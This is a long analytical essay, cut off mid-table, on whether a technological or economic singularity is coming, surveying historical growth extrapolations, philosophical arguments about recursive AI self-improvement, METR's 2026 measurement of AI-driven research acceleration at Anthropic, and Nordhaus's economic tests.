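World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). By 1980 the formula already required growth of 2.1 per cent, and more each year after that. But the population had grown larger than the formula predicted, and this lead hid the slowdown until the mid-1990s. In 1990, more than twenty years after growth began to slow, the totals were still an excellent fit.

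The curve stopped fitting because people had fewer children. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility" that they might choose to. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, in which von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that a stable population would require a birth rate about half that of 1960. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and discussed legislation and heavy taxes on large families. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). The world has around 8.3 billion people, and demographers in dozens of countries worry about too few births (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

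TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek warning to do something about population growth. Its larger point, according to Rocha, was that past data cannot predict systems that regulate themselves. The subtitle of von Foerster's paper makes its forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia, but the paper also claims to predict doomsday to within about ten years.

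Their confidence came partly from calculating how well earlier forecasters could have done. Using the same equation and the evidence of his own time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The predicted date seemed to converge as the data improved, but the forecast could still fail if people's behaviour changed.

The margin of 5.5 years was also too narrow because it covered uncertainty about the numbers in the equation but not about whether the equation would continue to apply. Even within this family of equations, the web tutorial *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits reasonably well.

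Demographers objected in the 1960s that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This limit rules out an infinite population, but it could not have been used to predict the formula's failure in the 1990s, because the formula didn't imply doubling that fast until 2025. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes about half the time left before the population becomes infinite, so even in 2016 the formula implied a doubling time of about five years, which is biologically possible.

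### Roodman's model of world output

If population growth slowed because richer people have fewer children, economic output may be a better quantity to extrapolate. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), assembled estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In 1990 dollars, they run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The early figures are partly conjecture. Roodman calculated the first by multiplying four million people by $400 each, the estimated income needed for subsistence.

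Von Foerster's equation has no randomness, but Roodman's model adds random shocks, so each run produces a different possible history with its own equivalents of the Black Death. In some runs output explodes to infinity thousands of years ago, and in others it has still not done so by the year 5000. When Roodman started the model from output in 2019, an explosion was all but certain, although he had hoped that randomness would make it only possible. The median date was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side.

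Roodman's date is close to Kurzweil's 2045, but the agreement means little. Roodman's date is when an equation for output reaches infinity, while Kurzweil's is when computing hardware reaches a level he judged sufficient. Roodman's data also stop in 2019, so his date doesn't take recent AI into account.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given year and then comparing its predictions with the next figure. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulated histories. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high, while the four since 1990 were all surprisingly low. The model therefore underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimates recent growth, which is a serious weakness in a forecast that starts from the present. Its median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7 per cent, about twice the usual rate of recent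 decades. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, the model implies a 50 per cent chance that annual growth will reach at least 30 per cent by 2043.

Standard growth theory can produce the same shape as the model, which supports the model beyond its good fit to the data. In Roodman's example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input instead of one, raising each from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36. Growth speeds up because richer societies invest more in technology, and one person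 can use an idea without taking it away from anyone else.

Many economists avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate. Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for his work on growth, joked that saying a quantity would eventually pass any limit was different from saying it would do so before Christmas. A fixed rate also fits the steady growth of rich countries over the past century or so.

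Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that one theory can explain both the long acceleration of economic growth and its recent steadiness. For most of history, more output meant more people, who had more ideas, which led to more output. This loop broke with the demographic transition, when families became smaller as countries grew richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people.

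Roodman does not treat 2047 as an ordinary forecast. In the technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), he calls the near-certainty of an explosion an "implausibility", though he doesn't think it invalidates the approach. He takes an infinity as a sign that the equation is being applied outside the conditions where it works. For instance, inventions take time to spread, which prevents infinite output but not very large output. His 16-year margin of error, like von Foerster's margin, does not account for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form.

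He then added natural resources to a version of the model without random shocks. The explosion came a thousand years sooner, but the growing economy used up its resources and output collapsed. Roodman concluded that the human economy is unstable and that the range of plausible futures is wide. The experiment also supports the complaint that singularity forecasts hide material conditions, because an equation with output as its only variable cannot show resources running out.

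### Kurzweil's law and the milestone chart

What Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns holds that evolutionary systems, including technology, change at an exponential rate. He expects that when a technology approaches its limits, people will invent another that gets past them. In 2001 he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. *Machines of Loving Grace* summarises the law as a claim that the singularity is "not just likely but inevitable".

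His charts of computing cover about a century, but another chart covers the history of life and technology. It plots major milestones by how long ago they happened and how long the next one took to follow. The points fall close to a straight line when both scales are logarithmic, meaning that each equal step multiplies the time by the same factor.

Much of this pattern could come from how people remember the past. If each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the time from the milestone to the present, the gaps shrink to nothing at the present, no matter what year the chart is drawn. A person in 1900 who listed many events from the nineteenth century and few from the ninth would have found a singularity around 1900.

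The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected a set of milestones that Kurzweil used, raised a similar worry in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He thought that fading memory alone could explain the pattern, because societies forget most events from the distant past. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on the list. Modis doubted that Thomas Edison would have agreed, or that people in a thousand years would know what Facebook was.

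Modis was frank about his data, which merged 302 milestones from fifteen lists into 28 clusters. One list came without dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. He assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Together, these mean that halving the gap doubles the change, so closely spaced milestones automatically count as rapid change.

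Modis then fitted two curves to the milestones. In the exponential one, each milestone brings about twice as much change as the last, so the gaps roughly halve. As in the hyperbolic example, gaps that keep halving add up to a finite time. This curve predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year later. Unlike the charts of computing power, the milestone data imply a literal singularity if the exponential fit is right. The other curve levels off and predicts the next milestones in 2033 and 2078.

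In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis noted that three milestones the exponential trend had predicted by 2018 had not appeared. He suggested that the milestone due around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. Infinite change did not arrive in 2022 or 2023, though Modis had warned that the date could be wrong by more than twenty years. The missing milestones are weaker evidence because there is no rule for what counts as one, and somebody else could have included the rise of deep learning.

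### S-curves and where they end

Modis objects more broadly that all natural growth follows an S-curve. In the standard version, the logistic curve, growth is proportional both to the amount already achieved and to the amount still to come. Growth looks exponential at first, is fastest halfway to its ceiling, and then slows. Cumulative US oil production looked exponential for nearly a century before its growth slowed.

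Early data can't reveal the ceiling of an S-curve, because the curve is almost exponential at first. Modis calculated that the exponential is only 15 per cent above the S-curve when the process has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling. He argued that a trend begins to affect society seriously once it reaches 7 to 13 per cent of its ceiling. It could then grow by a factor of 14 at most, which he thought too little for a singularity.

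This argument needs a known ceiling, and some of Modis's own ceilings were far too low:

- He expected at most an eightfold rise in the number of transistors on a microprocessor before growth stopped in the late 2020s. Intel's Poulson chip of 2012 had 3.1 billion transistors, so the limit would have been about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023.
- He put the ceiling for internet use at 72 per cent of people in the United States, and at 33 per cent outside the US and the European Union for the following decade or so. More than 90 per cent of Americans are now online, as are well over half of the people in the rest of the world.

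The clearest warning comes from Modis's two fits to world population. An S-curve fitted to data from 1900 to 2009 levels off below ten billion. One fitted to data from the time of Christ to 2000 levels off at 1.75 trillion around the year 2700. Using the same method with an earlier starting date raised the ceiling more than a hundredfold. Modis thought the larger figure more suitable for fiction than for science, although he did not rule it out.

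Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that new technologies take over from old ones and that any final ceiling is too distant to matter before the singularity. Modis replied that the chain of S-curves also levels off eventually, as when Italy built its railways in three waves and then largely stopped. Both could be right, since a series of technologies could have a ceiling and still pass human intelligence long before reaching it. A good exponential fit to a newer measure, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, does not make the ceiling any less uncertain.

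In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2005) accused Kurzweil of failing to define his terms precisely, check his data carefully or estimate uncertainties. These are fair criticisms of the milestone chart, but they do not show that growth will stop in time to prevent a singularity. The title of Modis's later paper, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, is a much stronger claim than his curves support.

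### Popper on trends and laws

Karl Popper objected to this kind of reasoning in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that a law of nature applies wherever its conditions hold, while a trend is a historical fact about a particular time and place that lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. His example was population growth, which he said might continue for thousands of years and then change within a decade. The world population growth rate peaked in 1968.

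He also argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because history depends on the growth of knowledge. Anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery.

The argument about knowledge is weaker against growth curves than the argument about trends. A forecaster can estimate how quickly discoveries will come without being able to describe them. In 1975 Gordon Moore could not have described the chips of 2005, but Moore's law held up well over those thirty years. The argument about knowledge is stronger against detailed descriptions of life after the singularity, because they depend on what a superintelligence would know.

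*The same old historicism, now on AI*, a blog post about Kurzweil and other futurists, applies Popper's critique of historicism to the singularity. It objects to futurists giving their predictions scientific status, not to the predictions themselves. A former analyst at the research firm Gartner replied in the comments that forecasters can state their facts and reasoning, wait, and find out what they missed. He reported that audits had found his team right about 82 per cent of the time. That is encouraging for forecasts of business technology, but predicting the security market a few years ahead is much easier than predicting the 2040s.

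*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places the singularity on the border between prophecy and what Popper called technological prediction. A technological prediction is a claim about what will happen if people take certain steps, for example that a bridge of a certain design will carry a certain load. The singularity resembles this because people would have to build it, but it also resembles prophecy because human reason supposedly could not understand it.

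The best reply to Popper is that conditional extrapolation is ordinary forecasting. Demographers and energy planners extend trends, state their assumptions, and revise the numbers when the assumptions fail. Popper did not object to conditional predictions. In 1962 von Foerster and his colleagues answered their critics in "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection is what follows from certain assumptions, and it becomes a forecast when someone claims that the assumptions will hold.

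Roodman fares fairly well by this standard, because he writes that an economic explosion will come "if the patterns of long-term history continue". Kurzweil fares less well. His calculation for 2045 also depends on conditions, including spending of a trillion dollars a year, but he calls the trend a law, which makes those conditions easy to forget.

A conditional forecast is only as credible as the reasons to expect its conditions to hold. The hyperbolic curves depended on a loop in which growth produced more people, who produced more ideas, which produced more growth. In the blog post "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled", Alexander (2019) argues that the loop failed when population growth slowed, but that AI could restart it by turning money into researchers without population growth. Whether AI can do that is a question about AI research that can't be answered from two thousand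 years of population estimates or twelve thousand years of world output.

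## Evidence from theory and measurement: whether AI that improves AI speeds up

Good's intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to make the next one easy enough for the process to continue. For half a century only philosophers and growth theorists could argue about this, because no AI system did enough research for anyone to measure the effect. In 2026 people began to measure it. AI now makes AI research considerably faster at at least one company, but it is still unclear whether that speed-up will produce further speed-ups.

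### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's paragraph as an argument with numbered premises. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

1. People will build AI before long.
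2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each step of his argument also assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He called such obstacles defeaters, and his examples include a nuclear war and a decision to prevent the research. The conclusion is therefore conditional, so Popper's complaint about prophecy does not apply to it, and a person can accept the whole argument and still doubt that superintelligence will arrive.

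Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

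In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, setting aside the traditional objection that brains do something no machine can copy. He disputes the claim that AI would then improve itself at an accelerating rate.

The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because improving the process would not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain may not be either, because a more accurate simulation of an ordinary brain would still have only ordinary intelligence. But programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. A critic who rejects this premise would have to believe that human intelligence happens to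 be at or near a ceiling. Thorstad has no separate objection to the premise, and he allows that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes "a hop, skip or jump" beyond what people already know.

They disagree about the third premise, which rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. Chalmers considered such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind.

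His evidence against them was brief. He suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replied that one example from the early years of computing can't show that returns stay high, because early researchers get the easiest discoveries. He added that using the example this way confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but didn't design computers.

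Chalmers answers the complaint about confusion well, because his argument doesn't need general intelligence. It works for any ability that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability, and he gave programming as an example. He says less about whether high returns would last. He pointed out that proportionality need hold only for one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence, perhaps fewer than a hundred. That is a smaller claim, but it still requires evidence that dozens of generations could pass without serious diminishing returns, and Turing's example does not provide that evidence.

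### Why Thorstad expects growth to slow

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, drug companies won US approval for more than forty drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

Thorstad also cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping Moore's law going for computer chips took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than from whoever works on them.

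Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Some slow steps are physical, such as mining materials and building chip factories. The transistors in the best chips are also only about ten atoms wide. Chalmers accepted that physics sets limits but doubted that human intelligence is close to them, so growth could go very far before stopping.

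Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose about 33 million times in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The chess example is weaker than it looks because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds.

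Thorstad concludes that the hypothesis is improbable to begin with and that its defenders need to provide strong evidence for it. That is reasonable, but he goes too far when he writes that its falsity "should be uncontroversial". His objections establish that several forces slow research down, but not that together they outweigh the force that speeds it up.

### A simple model of the loop

Growth theory has a standard way to compare these forces. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

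dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·E^λ

where c sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if, for example, teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, the same effort always produces the same percentage improvement. If β is above zero, the percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c·A^(−β)·E^λ. While people do the research, E depends mainly on hiring. Once AI does it, E can rise in proportion to A, because better software does better research. Replacing E with A makes the growth rate c·A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

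In the following numerical examples of the three cases, A starts at 1 and initially grows at 50 per cent a year, with continuous compounding.

| Years | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | Infinite | 7.4 | 4.0 |

With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, software quality in the equation grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity after four years. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the software keeps improving but at a falling rate. After 16 years it is 25 times as good as at the start and is improving by only 10 per cent a year. The two cases are hard to tell apart after one year, which makes early warning difficult.

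If ideas get harder to find, β is above zero, but growth can still either accelerate or fade, depending on the ratio λ/β. Bloom's figures for chips allow an estimate of this ratio. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip (A) doubled about 21 times, while research effort (E) rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. For growth to stay steady, E^λ must have risen by the same factor as A^β, which makes λ/β about 5. A leading example of diminishing returns therefore implies a ratio well above the break-even point of 1.

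A ratio of 5 for chips doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is coming, since the easy ideas in AI software may run out sooner. The model also assumes that research effort rises in proportion to A, but a chip with twice as many transistors does not make a researcher twice as good. Thorstad's point about computing power and performance is a serious objection to this assumption. If effort rose only with the fifth root of A, a ratio of 5 would be just enough to keep growth constant.

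Some versions of the argument ignore diminishing returns. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a model in which intelligence approaches infinity after 18 months. Thorstad points out that Bostrom assumed computers had improved at their historical rate under roughly constant effort. Bloom's eighteenfold increase in effort contradicts this assumption, which amounts to setting β at zero.

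Nobody has precisely determined the ratio for AI software. The researcher Tom Davidson (2026) wrote in November, in *Updates from METR report*, that whether the loop accelerates "could go either way". He was responding to the first detailed measurement of the loop from inside an AI company.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

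The main finding in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks. METR called it highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny reports that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low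 or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, and thought that other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought their forecasts forward because of the study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate.

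Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also wrote that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in more than one way. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions cover the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version. The public can therefore see some evidence that progress sped up but has to trust METR's judgment about the cause.

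Estimates from Anthropic's own staff are weaker evidence. According to Cotra, staff informally estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing its sample size, how it framed the questions, and earlier research showing that people judge their own speed-up badly.

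### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, it is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from extra computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, but described it as "not yet" twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was over two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording is consistent with that figure but not very informative.

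In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors in a filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had done so, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic's statement is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't confirm METR's assessment as a second measurement would.

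### Twice as fast on which scale

A claim that progress has doubled needs a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of progress. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no such scale. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but nobody knows whether a ten-point gain on a capability index is the same improvement at the top as at the bottom. Chalmers had met this problem in theory, admitting that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled version, such as its logarithm. He therefore required a measure that roughly matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

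The research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have concentrated on these subjects, where computers can check answers automatically. Automatic checking suits reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. Epoch AI warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

METR's time horizon avoids part of the scaling problem because its unit is time. A model's horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

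A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026 subtitled *Now 10x/Year*, had already estimated the same rate, up from an older estimate of one doubling every seven months. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026 the rate showed no sign of slowing, but it had not risen much further either. The horizons of public models appear to have grown exponentially and fast in 2026, without the shrinking doubling times that a hyperbolic curve requires. METR's study of Anthropic also used unreleased models, so the two results could both be right.

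### Theorems and judgement

By December 2026 AI had solved or helped solve some of the best-known problems in mathematics. In November researchers proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of AI. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the decades-old invariant subspace problem with a counterexample. OpenAI's systems had also found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, a long-standing goal in optimisation. Models also work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

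These results make Chalmers's first premise much easier to believe than it was in 2010, and they count against the view that machines cannot do original intellectual work. They don't show that AI is equally good at everything research requires. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, said he was not surprised.

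Chalmers had allowed for this with what he called correlation obstacles. Programming ability might improve itself rapidly while other abilities lag, but he expected enough abilities to rise together for the result to be interesting. For AI that improves AI, the important ability is choosing which experiments are worth doing. A proof checker can confirm a theorem in minutes, but the value of a research direction may take months to become clear, so training a model to choose well is much harder. If AI speeds up everything except that choice, the choice limits the overall speedup, as in Thorstad's arithmetic about the remaining tenth.

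### Whether scarce computing power stops the loop

AI research takes computing power to test ideas as well as time to think of them. If experiments are the limiting factor, a company could have a million AI systems doing research and make little more progress than before. The opposing view is that better researchers can get more out of the same computers by choosing experiments well and designing them to use less computing power.

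Cotra considers a middle case in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. AI progress comes partly from better software and partly from larger training runs, so for software alone to double the overall pace, it has to improve about two to three times as fast as before. In this case, doubling labour without adding computers multiplies research output by only the square root of two, so the speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so Cotra puts the increase needed by November 2026 at about tenfold. This is close to the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's staff, but METR's doubts about such surveys make the agreement weaker evidence.

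In the simple model, the same assumption halves λ when computing power is fixed, so λ/β must exceed 2, rather than 1, for growth to accelerate. The case in the table that reached infinity in four years had a ratio of exactly 2, so with fixed computing power it grows exponentially instead.

On a stricter view, labour and computing power are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses, so extra labour would achieve nothing without extra computers. Davidson argues that METR's result rules this out, because progress roughly doubled even though the growth of computing power had not accelerated. The argument is sound if METR is right about the cause. It doesn't exclude a shortage that becomes serious later, which Davidson always considered the most plausible version of the objection. He also notes that some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs, so better researchers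 might still have to wait for more chips.

METR reported no foreseeable bottlenecks, which would be important evidence against a later shortage. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

Code output is a less direct clue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, asked what this implies if engineers' other work is a bottleneck. If they used to spend half their time on code, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, then even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold increase would mean that the other work had also become faster, or that much of the new code is worth less than the old. One reader of Kwa's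 post favoured the second explanation, writing that his team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

### From a doubling to an explosion

METR's study is good evidence that AI's contribution to its own development is now large enough to measure. It is much weaker evidence that growth will accelerate without limit, because a doubling can happen whether λ is larger or smaller than β.

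Suppose that software improves at 50 per cent a year until AI starts to help, and that the rate then doubles to 100 per cent. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, AI could cause this by doubling research effort. If effort then rises in proportion to A, the software becomes four times as good in one year and its growth rate reaches 200 per cent. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, AI would have to quadruple research effort to double the rate. If effort again rises in proportion to A, the software takes two years to become four times as good, and by then its growth rate has fallen back to 50 per cent. METR's estimate describes the moment just after the growth rate first doubles.

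Davidson applies the new evidence to each stage of the loop, in which better AI supplies more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better AI. He became much more confident that better AI supplies a lot of extra labour, because a moderate rise in the index came with a large increase in labour. He changed his mind less about how far labour can replace computing power, and only a little about how much progress a given amount of effort produces. He now considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely, but far from inevitable. Anthropic likewise writes that AI able to design its own successor is "not inevitable" and that the company has not reached that point.

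Further measurements could settle more, especially if the growth rate keeps rising while the growth of computing power does not. But a slowdown would be ambiguous, because people might cause it on purpose. The growth rate would then fall just as it does when ideas run out, even if λ were well above β. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to a singularity was a decision not to proceed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow its improvement of AI, while METR's staff were still working at his company. When Chalmers discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not stop such research, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

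## Evidence from economic statistics and the spread of AI

METR's study covered one company, but if AI were transforming the whole economy, the effect would appear in the national accounts, the official statistics on what a country produces, earns and invests. In 2026 the US figures showed a boom in building data centres, but little sign that AI was making the economy more productive. This counts against the view that the singularity has already begun. Whether it counts against the singularity claim in general depends on how long people take to put a new technology to use.

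### What a singularity would do to growth

Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, doubling about every 35 years, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) defines an economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20 per cent a year, so that output doubles in less than four years. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it defines an event that anyone can check, which Kurzweil's version does not.

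William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, calculated that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2012. He argued that this alone implies nothing about economic growth, because people need food as well as information, and most businesses also need labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace other things with information as information gets cheaper.

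Suppose information becomes 10 per cent cheaper each year relative to other goods. With an elasticity of 1.25, consumers buy about 12.5 per cent more of it each year in relative terms, so their relative spending on it rises by about 2.5 per cent. Information slowly comes to make up nearly all of the economy, and the economy's growth rate approaches that of the information sector. With an elasticity of 0.75, consumers buy only 7.5 per cent more and spend relatively less on it each year, so further progress in information has less and less effect on economic growth.

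Spending on computers roughly fitted the higher elasticity after 2000, when its share of total spending rose from 2 to 2.6 per cent in a decade. At that pace, it would take about 155 years to reach half of all spending. Economic growth also could not exceed the information sector's growth rate, which is only 10 per cent in this example.

Nordhaus's other mechanism works through production and has no such ceiling. Businesses use labour and what he calls information capital, such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one, businesses rely more and more on information capital, and a shortage of labour no longer limits output. Information capital improves every year, and the economy also produces it, so more output means more capital, which produces still more output. The growth rate then rises exponentially, which makes output a double exponential.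 Output would still be finite at every date, so Nordhaus's singularity is not a literal one.

He simulated an economy with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth became extremely rapid after about seventy years. By year 80, nearly all income went to the owners of capital, but wages were still growing by 200 per cent a year because workers received a tiny share of an enormous output.

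### Nordhaus's seven tests

If the economy were heading for this kind of singularity, several statistics should already be moving in particular directions. Nordhaus checked seven such statistics, one on the demand side and six on the supply side, using US data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2014.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share on goods whose prices fall fastest | The share fell slightly | Negative |
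| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 and drifted down | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It rose by about half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
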